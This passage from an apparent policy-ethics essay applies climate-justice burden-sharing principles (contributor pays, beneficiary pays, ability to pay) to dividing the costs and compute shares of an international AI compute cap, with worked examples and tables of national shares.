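Developers could keep their full share of compute but use more of it to make AI safer. Some have already made promises of this kind. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to the problem of controlling superintelligence. For comparison, about 6% of Anthropic's research compute went to safety in one week of 2026, according to figures cited in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026). A contributor-pays rule might require every developer to use 10% of its compute for safety research, and the largest contributors 20%. One of the largest contributors, if it had a million chips, would then have to use an extra 100,000 for safety. It would give up as much as if governments had cut its share by 100,000 chips, but those chips would go towards reducing the danger.

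Gan models a developer that starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% in serving customers. If extra compute for safety comes from the customers' share, new capabilities arrive on the same dates as before. If it comes from capability research, progress slows and safety researchers have more time, but customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that becomes free once the research is finished. Taking the compute from customers loses less service if they would end up with more than 63.5% of all compute after the research was done. Below that level, some of it should come from capability research too.

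In the main scenario, the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%. Moving compute from customers to safety, especially early on, reduces that chance to 51%, but customers lose 11.5% of their services over the period. Gan took the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project and presents the results as consequences of that judgement, not as a forecast.

Gan compares sources of compute by how much safety each yields per unit of lost services, which can conflict with contributor-pays reasoning. A shopkeeper in Lagos who uses a chatbot did little to create the danger, so under contributor-pays reasoning the compute should come from capability research even when taking it from her would sacrifice fewer services for the same safety. In Gan's model, if customers could use all the compute that finished research frees, each unit of lost services yields about a quarter less safety when the compute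 comes from capability research. That is a moderate loss for placing the burden on the right party. The loss may not arise, because one leading developer's 2026 accounts suggest that at least 73% of its spending on compute went to things other than paying customers. At that level, Gan finds that taking compute from capability research sacrifices fewer services for the same safety.

The main weakness of safety compute is that inspectors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, though they can often tell training from customer use. A developer could instead give money or chips to independent researchers, who have less reason to mislabel their work. Money for safety could also come from a tax on AI chips, an idea that Gan credits to the economist Charles Jones. But everyone who buys chips would pay the tax, including weather services, so it would be a poor way to charge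 the contributors in particular.

### Who would really bear the cost

Any loss to a company leaves some group of people worse off. Suppose governments cut OpenAI's share by 20% and it decided to protect its research. Only about half of its compute serves customers, so they would lose 40% of the compute that serves them. OpenAI could ration its free service and raise its prices. The people who contributed least to the risk would then bear nearly all of the reduction, while the dangerous work continued at full speed.

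Governments could prevent this by holding larger contributors to a stricter version of Larsen and Dean's limit on capability research and leaving the rest of their compute alone. If developers must give up some compute, this is much better than reducing their overall share. Users would still wait longer for new models, but the hospital in Nairobi could keep using the ones it already has.

A bill for past contributions is harder to pass on to users. OpenAI would owe the same amount however many people it served, so if raising prices would increase its profits, it would have had reason to raise them without the bill. A charge on each chip or each answer would raise the cost of serving customers, and much of it would end up in prices. Governments that want the company's owners to pay should therefore base the bill on past conduct. Even pension funds and people who bought shares last week stood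 to gain from the company's success and could have known that it might face such a claim.

Responsibility varies more among employees. A founder who accepted the risk of catastrophe in return for a large shareholding has little to complain about if the shares lose value, but a receptionist who loses her job because the company cut costs contributed almost nothing to that risk. Any payment large enough to matter could lead to job losses, but so could a smaller share of compute, so the objection isn't specific to charging money. Governments could spend part of the fund on helping staff who lost their jobs.

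When a country's share is cut, the burden spreads much further. A smaller American share would affect a farmer in Iowa who never invested in AI and a rural clinic that uses it to read X-rays. The United States could instead keep its share, pay into an international fund, and recover the money from the developers it had encouraged. Taxpayers would have to cover whatever it chose not to recover, as their part of the cost of a policy their government adopted in their name.

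## Charging those who benefited

A pension fund that owns shares in Nvidia has made money from frontier AI without ever training a model. Under the contributor-pays principle, the fund itself owes nothing. The beneficiary-pays principle would charge it for its gain. Philosophers developed this second principle mainly for cases where the wrongdoers are dead or have no money. It fits AI awkwardly because the leading developers still exist and have money.

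### Gains from someone else's wrong

In *On Benefiting from Injustice*, Butt imagines four farmers on an island, each of whom needs 200 kilos of a root crop a year to survive. One works from dawn to dusk and harvests 700 kilos. The others work five hours a day and normally harvest 200 each. One of these three secretly tries to divert an underground river towards her own land but makes a mistake. Her crop and one neighbour's fail, while the third unexpectedly harvests 400 kilos. The culprit kills herself, and the neighbour with no crop will starve unless someone gives her 200 kilos. The hard worker can most easily spare them, but Butt thinks it would be wrong to turn to her first, because the lucky neighbour gained 200 kilos from the same act that ruined the victim.

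Butt's reason is that people who condemn an injustice can't consistently keep what it brought them. Suppose an enemy tampers with a will so that a family's estate goes to a stranger. The stranger says he is sorry and wishes it had never happened, but he keeps the estate. Butt writes that his refusal to give it up "undermines the condemnation."

The philosopher Robert Fullinwider objected that people don't owe anything for benefits they never asked for. In his example, a man pays builders to repave his driveway, but an enemy swaps the instructions and they repave his neighbour's instead. Fullinwider thinks paying would be generous of the neighbour, but not his duty. Butt replies that this seems right only because the full price is too much. If the work cost £500 and the neighbour would happily have paid £200, he can pay £200 and be no worse off than before, but charging him £500 would make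 him a victim too.

In the flooded kitchen, this limit means that if Maya's favour saved Tom $15 at a launderette, he owes at most $15 of the $900 repair. He owes nothing if Maya pays the whole bill, since Butt generally expects wrongdoers to pay first. But Butt thinks innocent beneficiaries become wrongdoers themselves if they keep their gains while knowing that nobody else will help the victim.

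### Heirs of the emitters

Climate ethicists liked the principle because it applies even when the emitters are dead, since their heirs still have the gains. Page (2008), in *Distributing the burdens of climate change*, argues that countries should help to manage the harmful side effects of activities they have gained from, whether or not they are to blame.

Page considers the objection that today's citizens never chose these benefits and could not have refused them. He replies with a principle of "fair reciprocity". People who have received a great deal from earlier generations can't repay them, but they can pass on the benefit by protecting their contemporaries and future generations. Page calls this only a partial solution. It explains why a lucky heir should do something for others, but less clearly why the heir should spend the money on climate change rather than on malaria, for example.

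*Give it up for climate change* (Page 2012) defends charging countries that benefited from past emissions, on the grounds of "unjust enrichment". On this view, a country can owe something even if the original emitters did nothing blameworthy. It would have to give up its gains until none were left or the harm was fully remedied, unless this would cause its people great hardship.

Some gains at other people's expense are harmless, though. Page (2024), in *Benefiting at the Expense of Climate Change*, borrows the example of a tenant who pays to heat her flat and so warms the one above. The upstairs tenant saves money as a result but owes her nothing. Page now thinks the stronger case rests on "wrongful enrichment", which requires someone to have acted wrongly in producing the gain. *The Normative Implications of Benefiting from Injustice* (2014) also argues for a limit: an innocent beneficiary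 has a strong duty to give up the gain only if other conditions are present.

If the principle requires a prior wrong, it can't help someone who has failed to show that AI developers did anything wrong. Nvidia's profits would then be like the upstairs tenant's warmth. If the developers did act wrongly, by knowingly exposing everyone to a serious danger, Butt would generally hold them liable first, and beneficiaries would owe only what the developers could not or would not cover.

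### Doubts about the switch

García-Portela (2022), in *Backward-Looking Principles of Climate Justice*, argues that charging beneficiaries instead of polluters may not solve the problems that prompted the change. One of these is that nobody can be sure which floods and droughts would have happened anyway. Polluters can refuse to pay for a flood that emissions didn't cause, and so can beneficiaries, because their duty is supposed to arise from the same emissions producing both the gain and the harm. García-Portela applies this point only to compensation and adaptation, not to the duty to cut emissions. It would not affect a compute cap either, since a cap also aims to prevent harm before anyone knows where it would fall.

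She also asks why ignorance should excuse a polluter. Many people who accept that excuse still think it fair to hold a chemical company strictly liable for an accident it could not have foreseen, if the law said so beforehand. García-Portela infers that they may really be objecting to unexpected bills, which upset people's plans. But a bill for the benefits of industrialisation would upset plans too, since people in rich countries have built their lives around that wealth. She doesn't claim that surprise excuses either group, only that it should excuse beneficiaries if it excuses polluters.

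Neither group has much basis for claiming surprise in the case of AI. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund bought shares in Anthropic in September 2025, more than two years after the company's chief executive signed the statement about extinction. The fund also chose to buy the shares, whereas the man with the new driveway did not choose his benefit. Fullinwider himself conceded that people who knowingly accept the proceeds of a wrong may have to help pay for it.

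Heyward (2021), in *Is the beneficiary pays principle essential in climate justice?*, doubts that climate justice needs the principle. Some philosophers use it to cap what polluters who didn't know they were causing harm owe at the amount they gained. Heyward replies that a decent person who accidentally hurts someone does what she reasonably can to help, whether or not she profited. Others turn to beneficiaries only when polluters can't pay, but Heyward asks why people with no right to their gains should keep them when polluters can pay.

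Page gives the beneficiary-pays principle a leading role, partly because it is hard to trace one country's losses to another's emissions. Heyward points out that Page counts only floods and other damage as losses when he criticises charging polluters, but also counts poor countries' lost chance to industrialise with cheap fossil fuels when he defends charging beneficiaries. Contributor-pays deals with the lost chance equally well, through the budget argument.

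Heyward calls the result "double or quits", meaning that climate ethicists should either drop the principle or give it the same standing as contributor-pays. Her question about waiting is a good one for climate change, where the harm far exceeds what polluters are likely to pay for. It has less force for a cap, because no costs remain to be shared once the developers have paid for the precautions.

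### Who has made money from frontier AI

Most of the clearest profits so far have gone to suppliers. Nvidia reported a profit of about $120 billion for the year to January 2026, up from about $4 billion three years earlier. It also recorded more than $20 billion in income tax, so the US Treasury has gained as well. Taiwan's TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, earned about $55 billion in 2025. ASML, the Dutch company that builds the only machines that can print the most advanced chips, earned about $11 billion. These totals include profits from non-AI business, such as iPhone processors.

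Developers have taken in a great deal of money but have spent most of it, or more than they took in. OpenAI reportedly lost about $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of $3.7 billion. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Much of that goes to cloud companies, which then pay suppliers. Broadcom, which helps Google produce its own AI chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the same quarter. Together they had the computing power of 2 million H100s, more than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

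A developer without profits can still make its shareholders rich. Qatar's fund bought shares in Anthropic that nearly doubled in value within five months. China has gained much less in sales. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms bring in about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

Suppose the cap again needed $10 billion a year for inspections and safety research. A 5% levy on the profits of Nvidia, TSMC and ASML would raise about $9.3 billion, with Nvidia paying $6 billion, TSMC $2.8 billion and ASML $0.5 billion. OpenAI would owe $2.8 billion if the bill were divided by compute, but it would pay nothing under this levy in a year when it lost money, however dangerous its models were.

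Measuring profit instead of conduct also changes the order of countries. Taiwan and the Netherlands train no frontier models, so they rank near the bottom by what their developers did but near the top by profit per person. Cutting the two countries' shares of compute would still miss many of the people who gained. Foreigners own most of TSMC, and Taiwan's government holds only about 6%, so a smaller share for Taiwan would hurt hospitals in Taipei while investors in New York kept their dividends. Because the gain is in money, it makes more sense to collect money from the people who received it.

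Charging those who benefited is difficult because profits are hard to trace. Mintz-Woo notes in *Compensation Duties* that an oil company's profits pass to shareholders, janitors and the shopkeepers who serve them, and that nobody keeps oil money in a separate account. AI profits should be easier to trace because they are newer and more concentrated, but many people hold Nvidia shares through pension funds without knowing it.

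Charging those who benefited also requires deciding how much of their profit came from the wrong. Butt compares what happened with what would have happened without the injustice. If a more careful AI industry would still have earned Nvidia $80 billion, only the other $40 billion would count. The $80 billion is a made-up figure, and people could argue endlessly over any real estimate.

Mintz-Woo also worries about incentives. A warming world needs flood defences, but companies won't sell them if they have to give up whatever they earn from climate change. Some companies likewise profit from the dangers of AI by repairing software flaws that AI models have found, and others could profit by building devices to monitor data centres under a cap. Charging them for those gains would discourage work that makes people safer.

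### Charging users

Profit is only one kind of benefit. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much money they would want to give up generative AI for a month. They estimated from the answers that it was worth about $97 billion to American users in 2024, beyond what they paid for it. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google together took in about $7 billion from it in the United States that year. If usefulness counted in the same way as income, users would owe more than nine tenths of the American charge.

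Charging countries for how much they benefit from AI would also penalise some that did little to create the risk. Microsoft estimated that 64% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates and 61% in Singapore used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 28% in the United States. Singapore could then owe more per person than the United States, where OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are based.

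Butt's limit would stop governments from charging users more than AI was worth to them, but that value is hard to measure. He concedes that a man could always claim to prefer his old driveway, and an office worker whose employer makes her use a chatbot may sincerely prefer her old job. Butt thinks the problem is smaller for companies, whose gains appear in their accounts. A more basic reason not to charge ordinary users is that they would have gained just as much from an equally useful model built safely. If people should be charged only for gains that depend on wrongdoing, the shopkeeper in Lagos should not be charged for most of what she gains from her chatbot.

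Developers might instead ask for credit for the benefits they have brought others. Mintz-Woo, building on work with the economist Justin Leroux, defends a principle under which the polluter pays, then receives. A polluter first pays those it harms, in proportion to the harm. It may then collect from people who gained without doing anything, such as a wine grower in Oregon whose grapes improve as the weather warms. A grower who moved her vines or changed her methods to suit the new climate keeps what she earned, which preserves the incentive to adapt. Unlike Butt, Mintz-Woo considers the original activity wrong only if the polluter doesn't make the payments it owes.

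In AI, the counterpart of the lucky wine grower might be a bank that never bought an AI service but uses a web browser that is safer because a model found flaws in it. Customers who buy the service have already paid the developer something for their gain, but the bank has not. The developer could ask the bank for a contribution, though only after paying for the danger it had created. It could not subtract the bank's gain from what it owed to people in Lagos or Nairobi. Nor would the principle entitle the developer to a larger share of compute, because its claim is to money from the bank.

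### Charging people for being safer

The cap itself would also benefit almost everyone alive by making a catastrophe less likely. If each person's safety counted equally, countries would owe in proportion to their populations, and India would pay about $1.8 billion of a $10 billion annual bill while the United States paid about $420 million. If governments instead put these proportions into the formula for adjusting shares, with λ at one half, India's baseline would fall by about 9% before rescaling and the American one by about 2%. After rescaling, the United States would have a larger share than with no adjustment, even though it did the most to create the danger.

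By the same reasoning, Lena should pay for the blast-proof store because it protects her from Viktor's dynamite, even though it only restores the safety she had before he moved the dynamite in. Butt's argument doesn't support charging her, because she has gained nothing from Viktor's wrong. People in danger might still agree to share the cost of a cap when nobody else will pay, as they do for flood defences, but that would be a practical arrangement, not a debt for a benefit.

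Some companies would gain from a cap in a way that does justify a charge, because limiting the supply of chips would make the ones they already own more valuable. If the rent for an H100 rose from $2 to $3 an hour, a company that rented out 100,000 of them around the clock for a year would receive an extra $876 million without doing anything to earn it. Governments could collect much of this by auctioning permits for existing chips as well as new ones. The charge would fall heavily on the large cloud companies, but it wouldn't depend on whether they had supplied the most reckless developer or only weather forecasters.

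## Charging those most able to pay, and combining the principles

Unlike the contributor-pays and beneficiary-pays principles, the ability-to-pay principle requires no connection with frontier AI. Norway, which is rich but trains almost no frontier models, would therefore pay more per person than most countries. In the flooded kitchen example, Priya would pay because she earns the most, even though she was away all week. Most countries fund their fire brigades in much the same way, and few taxpayers object to paying for fires they didn't start, although the principle sounds unfair.

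### Shue's other two principles

Shue's paper defending the principle of cleaning up one's own mess contains two more principles. One is that when several parties must contribute to a common effort, those with the most resources should normally contribute the most. Shue imagines three parties with incomes of $9,000, $3,000 and $900 a year, where the poorest needs $750 to survive. If each pays a third of its income, the richest pays ten times as much as the poorest and still has $6,000 left, but the poorest has only $600 and can't survive. The rate should therefore rise with wealth, whether or not the richest party came by its money fairly.

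The usual objection is that such a charge discourages people from getting rich. Shue answers that people need some incentive to produce more, but not an unlimited one, and that maximum production isn't always a good goal. The second answer suits a compute cap unusually well, because if ability to pay were measured by the number of chips a company owned, the charge would discourage companies from buying chips, which governments with a cap already want.

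Shue's remaining principle is to guarantee everyone a minimum. It applies when some people have too little for a decent life, others have far more than enough, and the world has plenty for everyone. People below the minimum may still have to cooperate, but others should cover the cost. Shue compares making them bear it themselves to making a starving man stop looking for food and help mend someone's leaking roof, with no promise of a meal.

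A cap could put poor countries in that position. Malawi might have to register its chips and admit inspectors, though it has hardly any chips and most of its people have no electricity. On Shue's view, rich countries should pay for the inspections and make sure Malawians can meet basic needs such as food and clean water. That minimum doesn't entitle Malawi to compute unless its basic services come to depend on compute.

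### The innocent rich

Norwegians could ask why they should bear the burden of a danger they did so little to create. Caney (2010), in *Climate change and the duties of the advantaged*, considers the same complaint about climate change. If the rich don't pay, either the poor must or nobody does and the victims suffer. Innocent people bear a burden in all three cases, and the rich can bear it most easily.

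But Caney is discussing the Remainder, his term for the part of the problem that polluters can't fairly pay for because they are dead or poor, or because the warming has natural causes. Maya is alive and can find $900, and the leading developers can pay for precautions. Charging Norway for part of those precautions would let the developers pass on a cost they created. Under ability to pay, a developer that doubled the danger would also owe nothing extra unless doing so had made it richer. Ability to pay is therefore a poor first principle for a cap, though it may still be a good second one.

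McLaughlin (2019), in *Climate Change Burden Sharing*, gives ability to pay the leading role for climate change, partly because he thinks a country's wealth today roughly indicates whether it exceeded its fair share of emissions in the past. He argues that nobody can work out what Britain's fair share was in 1900, because it depended on what else Britons had, what everyone else had, and how easily each country could have used other sources of energy. Richer countries had weaker claims to emit, since they had more of everything else and could switch more easily, so they were more likely to exceed their shares. McLaughlin accepts that current wealth is misleading for countries that have only recently become rich or poor.

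For AI, wealth is a misleading stand-in for contribution much more often. Germany grew rich on cars, machinery and chemicals long before anyone trained a frontier model, while China has much less income per person and trains far more frontier AI. A stand-in is also less necessary, because the history of frontier AI is short and chip purchases leave records. If Norway and Germany should pay for a cap, it must be because charging by ability to pay is fair in its own right.

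*Climate Finance*, a blog post from the United Nations research institute UNU-WIDER, defends charging those most able to pay on different grounds. Charging polluters for damage means comparing the actual world with one in which they had polluted less, and nobody knows how rich or poor that world would be. The post appeals instead to the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. People who didn't know which country they would live in would probably want special protection for the most vulnerable ones. This is a good reason to protect Malawi, but it doesn't explain why Norway should pay before OpenAI does. Billing for precautions rather than damage also avoids the need for a hypothetical comparison, because inspectors' salaries are a known cost.

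The people most able to pay may not have been born yet. If AI makes later generations much richer, governments could borrow money for the cap and leave them to repay it. McLaughlin discusses similar proposals for climate change and cites the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who compares them to extortion because future people have no say. Caney adds that prevention is cheaper now and that some later harms would be impossible to avoid. These are reasons not to delay the cap, but they don't count against adopting it now with borrowed money. A better objection to borrowing is that the developers can afford to pay, so later generations don't need to.

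### What it means to be able to give up compute

Income is an obvious measure of who can afford a bill, but it is less useful when the burden is compute. Norway, for example, is rich enough to bear the loss of many chips but has few. Existing compute is another possible measure, since a company with a million chips can spare more than one with a thousand. However, compute is also the usual measure of contribution, so an index that combined the two would count the same chips twice. Rich countries without data centres would also give up nothing.

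Skill in safety research is another kind of ability, and a country with many good researchers could reasonably do more of the work. But who should pay for that work is a separate question. If the best plumber in the street lives next door, she is the right person to mend the burst hose, but the housemates should still pay her. Treating skill as a reason to charge more would also penalise any developer that had built a strong safety team.

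McLaughlin also mentions a measure from the philosopher David Miller, which is how easily a country could cut its emissions. The equivalent for AI would be how much compute a country could give up without losing anything its people need. A country that uses most of its chips to develop stronger models could give up more than one that uses them all in hospitals, even if both had the same income and number of chips. This is probably the best measure if countries have to bear the burden by giving up compute, but it depends on whether inspectors can tell what the chips are used for.

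Whichever kind of income governments use, they must also choose between a country's total income and its income per person. The choice matters greatly for China, which has the world's second-largest economy but an income per person close to the world average. Grimm, Eckstein and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a political compromise on the contributor base question within the NCQG*, describe this problem in negotiations over a new goal for climate finance. Canada focused on the ten countries with the largest cumulative carbon dioxide emissions, which include China, but also suggested including every country with an income above $52,000 per person, adjusted for local prices, whatever its emissions. The income rule alone would bring in Qatar but not China. Switzerland would have charged the ten largest current emitters if their income per person was above some threshold. China is the largest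 current emitter, so its obligation would have depended entirely on the threshold.

China had already been paying voluntarily. Grimm and colleagues cite an estimate that it provided about $45 billion of climate finance to developing countries between 2013 and 2022, roughly 6% of what the traditional donors gave. A country can evidently afford to help others while many of its own people are poor.

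Charging by ability to pay would also change the order of companies. Saudi Aramco makes tens of billions of dollars a year from oil, so if ability were measured by profit, it would owe more for a compute cap than OpenAI, which has lost money. If ability were measured by what investors think a company is worth, OpenAI would again be near the top.

### Caney's two principles

Caney combines contribution and ability in a fixed order. First, people should bear the burden of the climate change they have caused, unless this would push them below a decent standard of living. Second, the wealthy should bear the rest of the burden, which he calls the Remainder, and should bear more of it if their wealth arose unjustly.

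Caney defends the second principle by comparing two equally rich people. One made her money in ways that involved excessive emissions, and the other did not. Both can object that taxing them would slow economic growth or restrict their freedom, but only the second can add that she came by her money fairly. The second therefore has a better case for keeping her money, so the first should pay more. Caney extends the principle to all unjust wealth, because the same reasoning applies to fortunes from slavery or stolen land. He leaves open how much more the owners of such wealth should pay.

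For a compute cap, the first principle would settle who bears nearly all of the burden, because none of the danger is natural, few of the main contributors are poor, and most of the compute dates from after developers knew about the risk. The remainder comes mostly from people such as academic researchers, who published important methods and never had much money. To divide that part exactly as Caney proposes, negotiators would have to work out, for example, how much of Belgium's wealth came from the Congo. They seem unlikely to do this to pay for data centre inspections, and an ordinary charge on rich countries would be close enough.

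Caney concludes that those who emitted too much in the recent past should have smaller quotas now, and that the poor have a stronger claim to emit than the rich. This is some support for giving contributors to AI risk smaller shares of compute. But he thinks taxes could also put his principles into practice, so his argument doesn't show that contributors should give up compute rather than money.

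### Contributors that need compute

The exception for poverty responds to cases like China's. Its carbon dioxide emissions overtook America's in 2006, but Caney points out that they were still only 4.7 tonnes per person, compared with 19.3 in the United States. A poor state could likewise contribute to AI risk while relying on AI for basic services. India trains few frontier models today, but suppose it trained several and also used AI to read X-rays in villages without a radiologist. Cutting its whole share of compute could leave those villages without a service they can't replace.

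But exempting India altogether would go too far. Shue distinguished elsewhere between subsistence emissions, which people need to live, and luxury emissions. McLaughlin's example of luxury is British households competing to put up the most Christmas lights. Using AI to read X-rays is like subsistence emissions, while training a model to overtake a competitor is closer to luxury, even in a poor country. Caney also expects poor countries to develop without high emissions when they can do so without much burden to themselves. Existing models could serve most clinics, so poverty would seldom excuse a new frontier training run.

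It therefore makes sense to protect particular uses of compute. A poor contributor would keep the chips that run its basic services and could still lose some of those it uses for capability research.

### An index of responsibility and capacity

Under Caney's approach, ability to pay comes into play only after contributors have paid what they can. Baer, Athanasiou and colleagues, in *The Greenhouse Development Rights Framework*, a 2008 proposal for dividing the cost of climate action, instead gave each country a single score that took both into account from the start. They began with a threshold of $7,500 a year per person, a little above their estimate of a global poverty line. A country's capacity, C, is its share of all the income in the world above that threshold. Its responsibility, R, is its share of carbon dioxide emissions since 1990, leaving out those from consumption below the threshold.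 The country's share of the cost is then:

RCI = aR + bC

The weights a and b add up to 1. Baer and colleagues set both at one half, though McLaughlin reports that the original version gave ability 60% and responsibility 40%.

The threshold applies to individual incomes, not national averages. Baer and colleagues imagine two countries, Fairland and Unfairland, each with a million people and an average income of $5,000. Everyone in Fairland earns exactly that, so the country has no capacity. In Unfairland, 1% of people earn $401,000 and the rest earn $1,000. Its 10,000 rich residents each have $393,500 above the threshold, which gives the country a capacity of about $3.9 billion. An index based on averages would put Unfairland's capacity at zero too, and its rich residents' income would not be counted.

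For 2010, the index gave the United States 33.1% of the world's bill, China and Germany 5.5% each, and India 0.5%. Baer and colleagues projected that China's share would rise to 15.2% by 2030 as its people grew richer and its emissions accumulated.

A rough version for compute can measure contribution by where AI chips are located. About 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and 10% to China. Developers train almost no frontier AI in Germany or India, so the table below counts both countries' contributions as zero. It measures capacity to pay by the International Monetary Fund's estimates of national output in 2025, about $30.6 trillion for the United States, $19.4 trillion for China, $5.0 trillion for Germany and $4.1 trillion for India. The table uses output at market exchange rates because a chip costs about as many dollars in India as in Germany. The percentages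 divide a cost among these four countries only.

| Basis of the charge | United States | China | Germany | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution only | 88% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Capacity only (total income) | 52% | 33% | 8% | 7% |
| Half contribution, half total income | 70% | 23% | 4% | 3% |
| Capacity only (income above $7,500 per person) | 68% | 21% | 11% | 0% |
| Half contribution, half income above $7,500 | 78% | 17% | 5% | 0% |

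The United States bears more than half the burden in every row. With total income as the measure of capacity, moving ten percentage points of weight from capacity to contribution raises the US share of the burden by 3.6 points and lowers China's by 2.1. The original 60:40 weighting would give the United States 66% and China 25%. Germany's share depends almost entirely on the weights, because it bears none of the burden as a contributor and 8% or 11% as a rich country.

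The choice between total income and income above the threshold matters nearly as much. If total income counts, India owes almost as much as Germany, although the average German earns about twenty times as much as the average Indian. If only income above the threshold counts, India owes nothing, and China's share on capacity alone falls from 33% to 21%. But these rows apply the threshold to national averages, which leaves out Indians whose incomes are above it. A proper index would count their income, as Baer and colleagues did.

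The Center for Global Development's *Climate finance fair shares revisited* describes multiplying responsibility and capacity instead of adding them. The simplest version multiplies each country's total contribution by its income per person. In the example, the United States would then pay 98%, China 2% and Germany nothing. People should prefer multiplication if they think wealth should increase what contributors owe without making innocent countries pay. Addition is better for those who think the rich should help regardless of their responsibility.

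No calculation can settle that disagreement. The Stockholm Environment Institute's *Climate Equity Reference Calculator*, a later tool built on the index, lets users choose the settings rather than giving a single correct result. Presumably, American negotiators would choose total income with no weight on contribution, and Chinese negotiators the opposite.

The percentages also divide a cost, not the cap itself. Ives (2025), in *Calculating countries' fair shares for addressing climate change*, criticises studies that mix sharing costs with sharing rights to emit. A country that owes 70% of the cost of a cap doesn't therefore deserve only 30% of the compute. The Climate Equity Reference Project suggests that the index can divide any climate effort that has a price, so one could put a price on compute. If the four countries owed $10 billion a year, India's share on the third row would be about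 $350 million, which would rent roughly 20,000 H100s for a year at $2 an hour. A country with only 30,000 H100s would much rather owe that money than give up the use of 20,000 of them.

### When all three principles agree

Shue concludes that, in practice, his three principles all imply that the rich industrialised countries should initially bear the costs of protecting the environment. He later wrote an article about this kind of agreement between principles and drew on it for an essay in the Mary Robinson Foundation's *The Many Faces of Climate Justice* (2015). The Center for Global Development's *Who should pay* gives his view some numerical support. It finds that the United States should provide at least 40% of climate finance, and that countries outside the traditional group of donors should provide 20–30% under several measures of income and past emissions.

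The contribution, benefit and ability-to-pay principles also give similar results for some of the main cases in AI. The United States ranks first under all three, because its companies did most to create the danger, its investors and suppliers have made a great deal of money, and it has the largest economy at market exchange rates. Google also meets all three criteria, while Malawi meets none. The results differ for Germany, which is rich but contributed little, and for Taiwan, whose chip industry has gained far more than its developers have contributed. China ranks near the top under all three principles, but the amount it would owe varies greatly between them.

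When the principles assign the largest burden to the same country, governments can act without agreeing on which principle justifies it. A negotiator who cares only about contribution and one who cares only about wealth can both sign a treaty under which the United States bears the largest burden. Similarly, if Maya had flooded the kitchen, worn the clean shirts and earned the highest salary, the housemates could send her the bill without deciding which of these was the reason she should pay.

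They still wouldn't know which fact made it fair, which would matter once the facts changed. If American developers stopped training frontier models and Chinese ones carried on, charging by contribution would increasingly put the burden on China, while charging by ability to pay would still put it on the United States. Having three reasons to charge someone also doesn't triple what they owe. Maya would owe $900 at most. Every row of the table puts the United States first, but the American share ranges from 52% to 88%.

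The agreement between the three principles is also weaker evidence than it looks. In climate ethics, the same factories produced the emissions, the gains and the wealth, so it isn't surprising that the principles pick out the same countries. More importantly, the principles agree about who should pay but not about how. Someone who charges the United States because it is rich or has gained from AI has good reason to accept money. The case for taking compute instead has to rest on something particular about the country's contribution to the risk, and the other two principles don't strengthen that case.

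## Whether smaller shares for the leaders would defeat the cap

A fair division of compute would do little good if the United States rejected it. Nobody can force the country to give up its chips, and a cap without it would limit very little, because it has almost three quarters of the world's AI compute. China could refuse too, and use the time to catch up. Insisting on smaller shares for the main contributors might therefore leave the world with no cap at all, which would put the hospital in Nairobi in more danger than an unfair cap would.

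### What a leading state would sign

In *International Paretianism*, the American law professors Posner and Weisbach (2013) defend a strict version of this objection for climate change. They argue that a treaty should advance the interests of every state that joins. They admit that this may sound obvious, but it rules out nearly all the major proposals for a climate treaty. They therefore want people to stop trying to use a climate treaty to right past wrongs or redistribute wealth. Bernstein, in *No Justice in Climate Policy?*, explains that writers who take this view think years of failed negotiations have shown moral appeals to be worse than ineffective.

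"Worse off" here means worse off than without a treaty, so a treaty could give contributors somewhat smaller shares and still leave them better off. Suppose, using invented figures, that the United States values a cap that preserves its present share at $2 trillion, because the cap would make a catastrophe less likely, and values each percentage point of the world's compute at $100 billion. It would still gain from signing if it lost fewer than 20 points. In the earlier example, where it held 75% of compute, adjusting for contribution with λ at one half reduced its share by 8.3 points, a loss it would value at $830 billion. Its net gain would be $1.17 trillion, and it would gain from signing at any λ below about 0.85. Equal shares per person would reduce its share by 70.8 points, so it would refuse them.

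Posner and Weisbach's condition also permits some strange treaties. If the United States expected to lose from a cap and Kenya expected to gain, Kenya could pay the United States to join, and both would be better off. That would be like Lena paying Viktor to get rid of his dynamite. Poor countries might well reject such a treaty out of anger, even if it made them safer.

The usual reply is that feasibility limits what people can agree on but doesn't determine what is fair. If Maya refuses to pay more than $300 for the flooded kitchen and nobody can make her, Tom and Priya may be wise to take the money and split the other $600, but their agreement doesn't show that Maya owed only $300. This matters in practice because negotiators who remember that they settled for too little can ask for more when their position improves.

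Companies also lack the veto that states have. Congress could accept whatever national share American diplomats negotiated, then give OpenAI and Google less of it because of their contributions to the risk, without needing any foreign government's approval.

### Chips and robots

The United States and China have no obvious rule for dividing the caps. Plan A would cap robots as well as compute, and China has the larger robot industry. An equal limit per person would reduce China's lead in robots, while the United States would object to fixing the limits at whatever each country had on the day it signed. For chips, their preferences would probably reverse, because limits based on existing holdings would favor the United States, while equal shares per person would give China about four times as much as the United States. A package covering both might therefore be easier to negotiate than either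 cap alone, although the governments would also have to agree on what counts as a robot. In the scenario, a permit for one robot costs about $200,000 in 2032 and the American limit is 80 million robots, so one percent of that limit would be worth about $160 billion.

A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan doubts that the United States and China could agree even on how to settle disputes, because any procedure one accepted would tend to be unacceptable to the other. The critic also thinks China may see no need for a deal because, though perhaps eight months behind in AI models, it leads in electricity, batteries, industrial robots and much else. The AI Futures Project conceded that China would have less reason to sign if it expected to catch up, but thought the United States would then have more, since the side falling behind usually wants a deal more than the leader does.

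If that is right, contributor-pays reasoning has a serious practical problem, because it takes the most from the country with the least reason to sign. But it also makes the cap more attractive to the country in second place. With λ at one half, China's share would rise from 15% to 19.8%. American negotiators might accept this in exchange for Chinese inspections, but they would be doing so to win China's consent rather than to make up for past contributions to the risk.

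### Kyoto and Montreal

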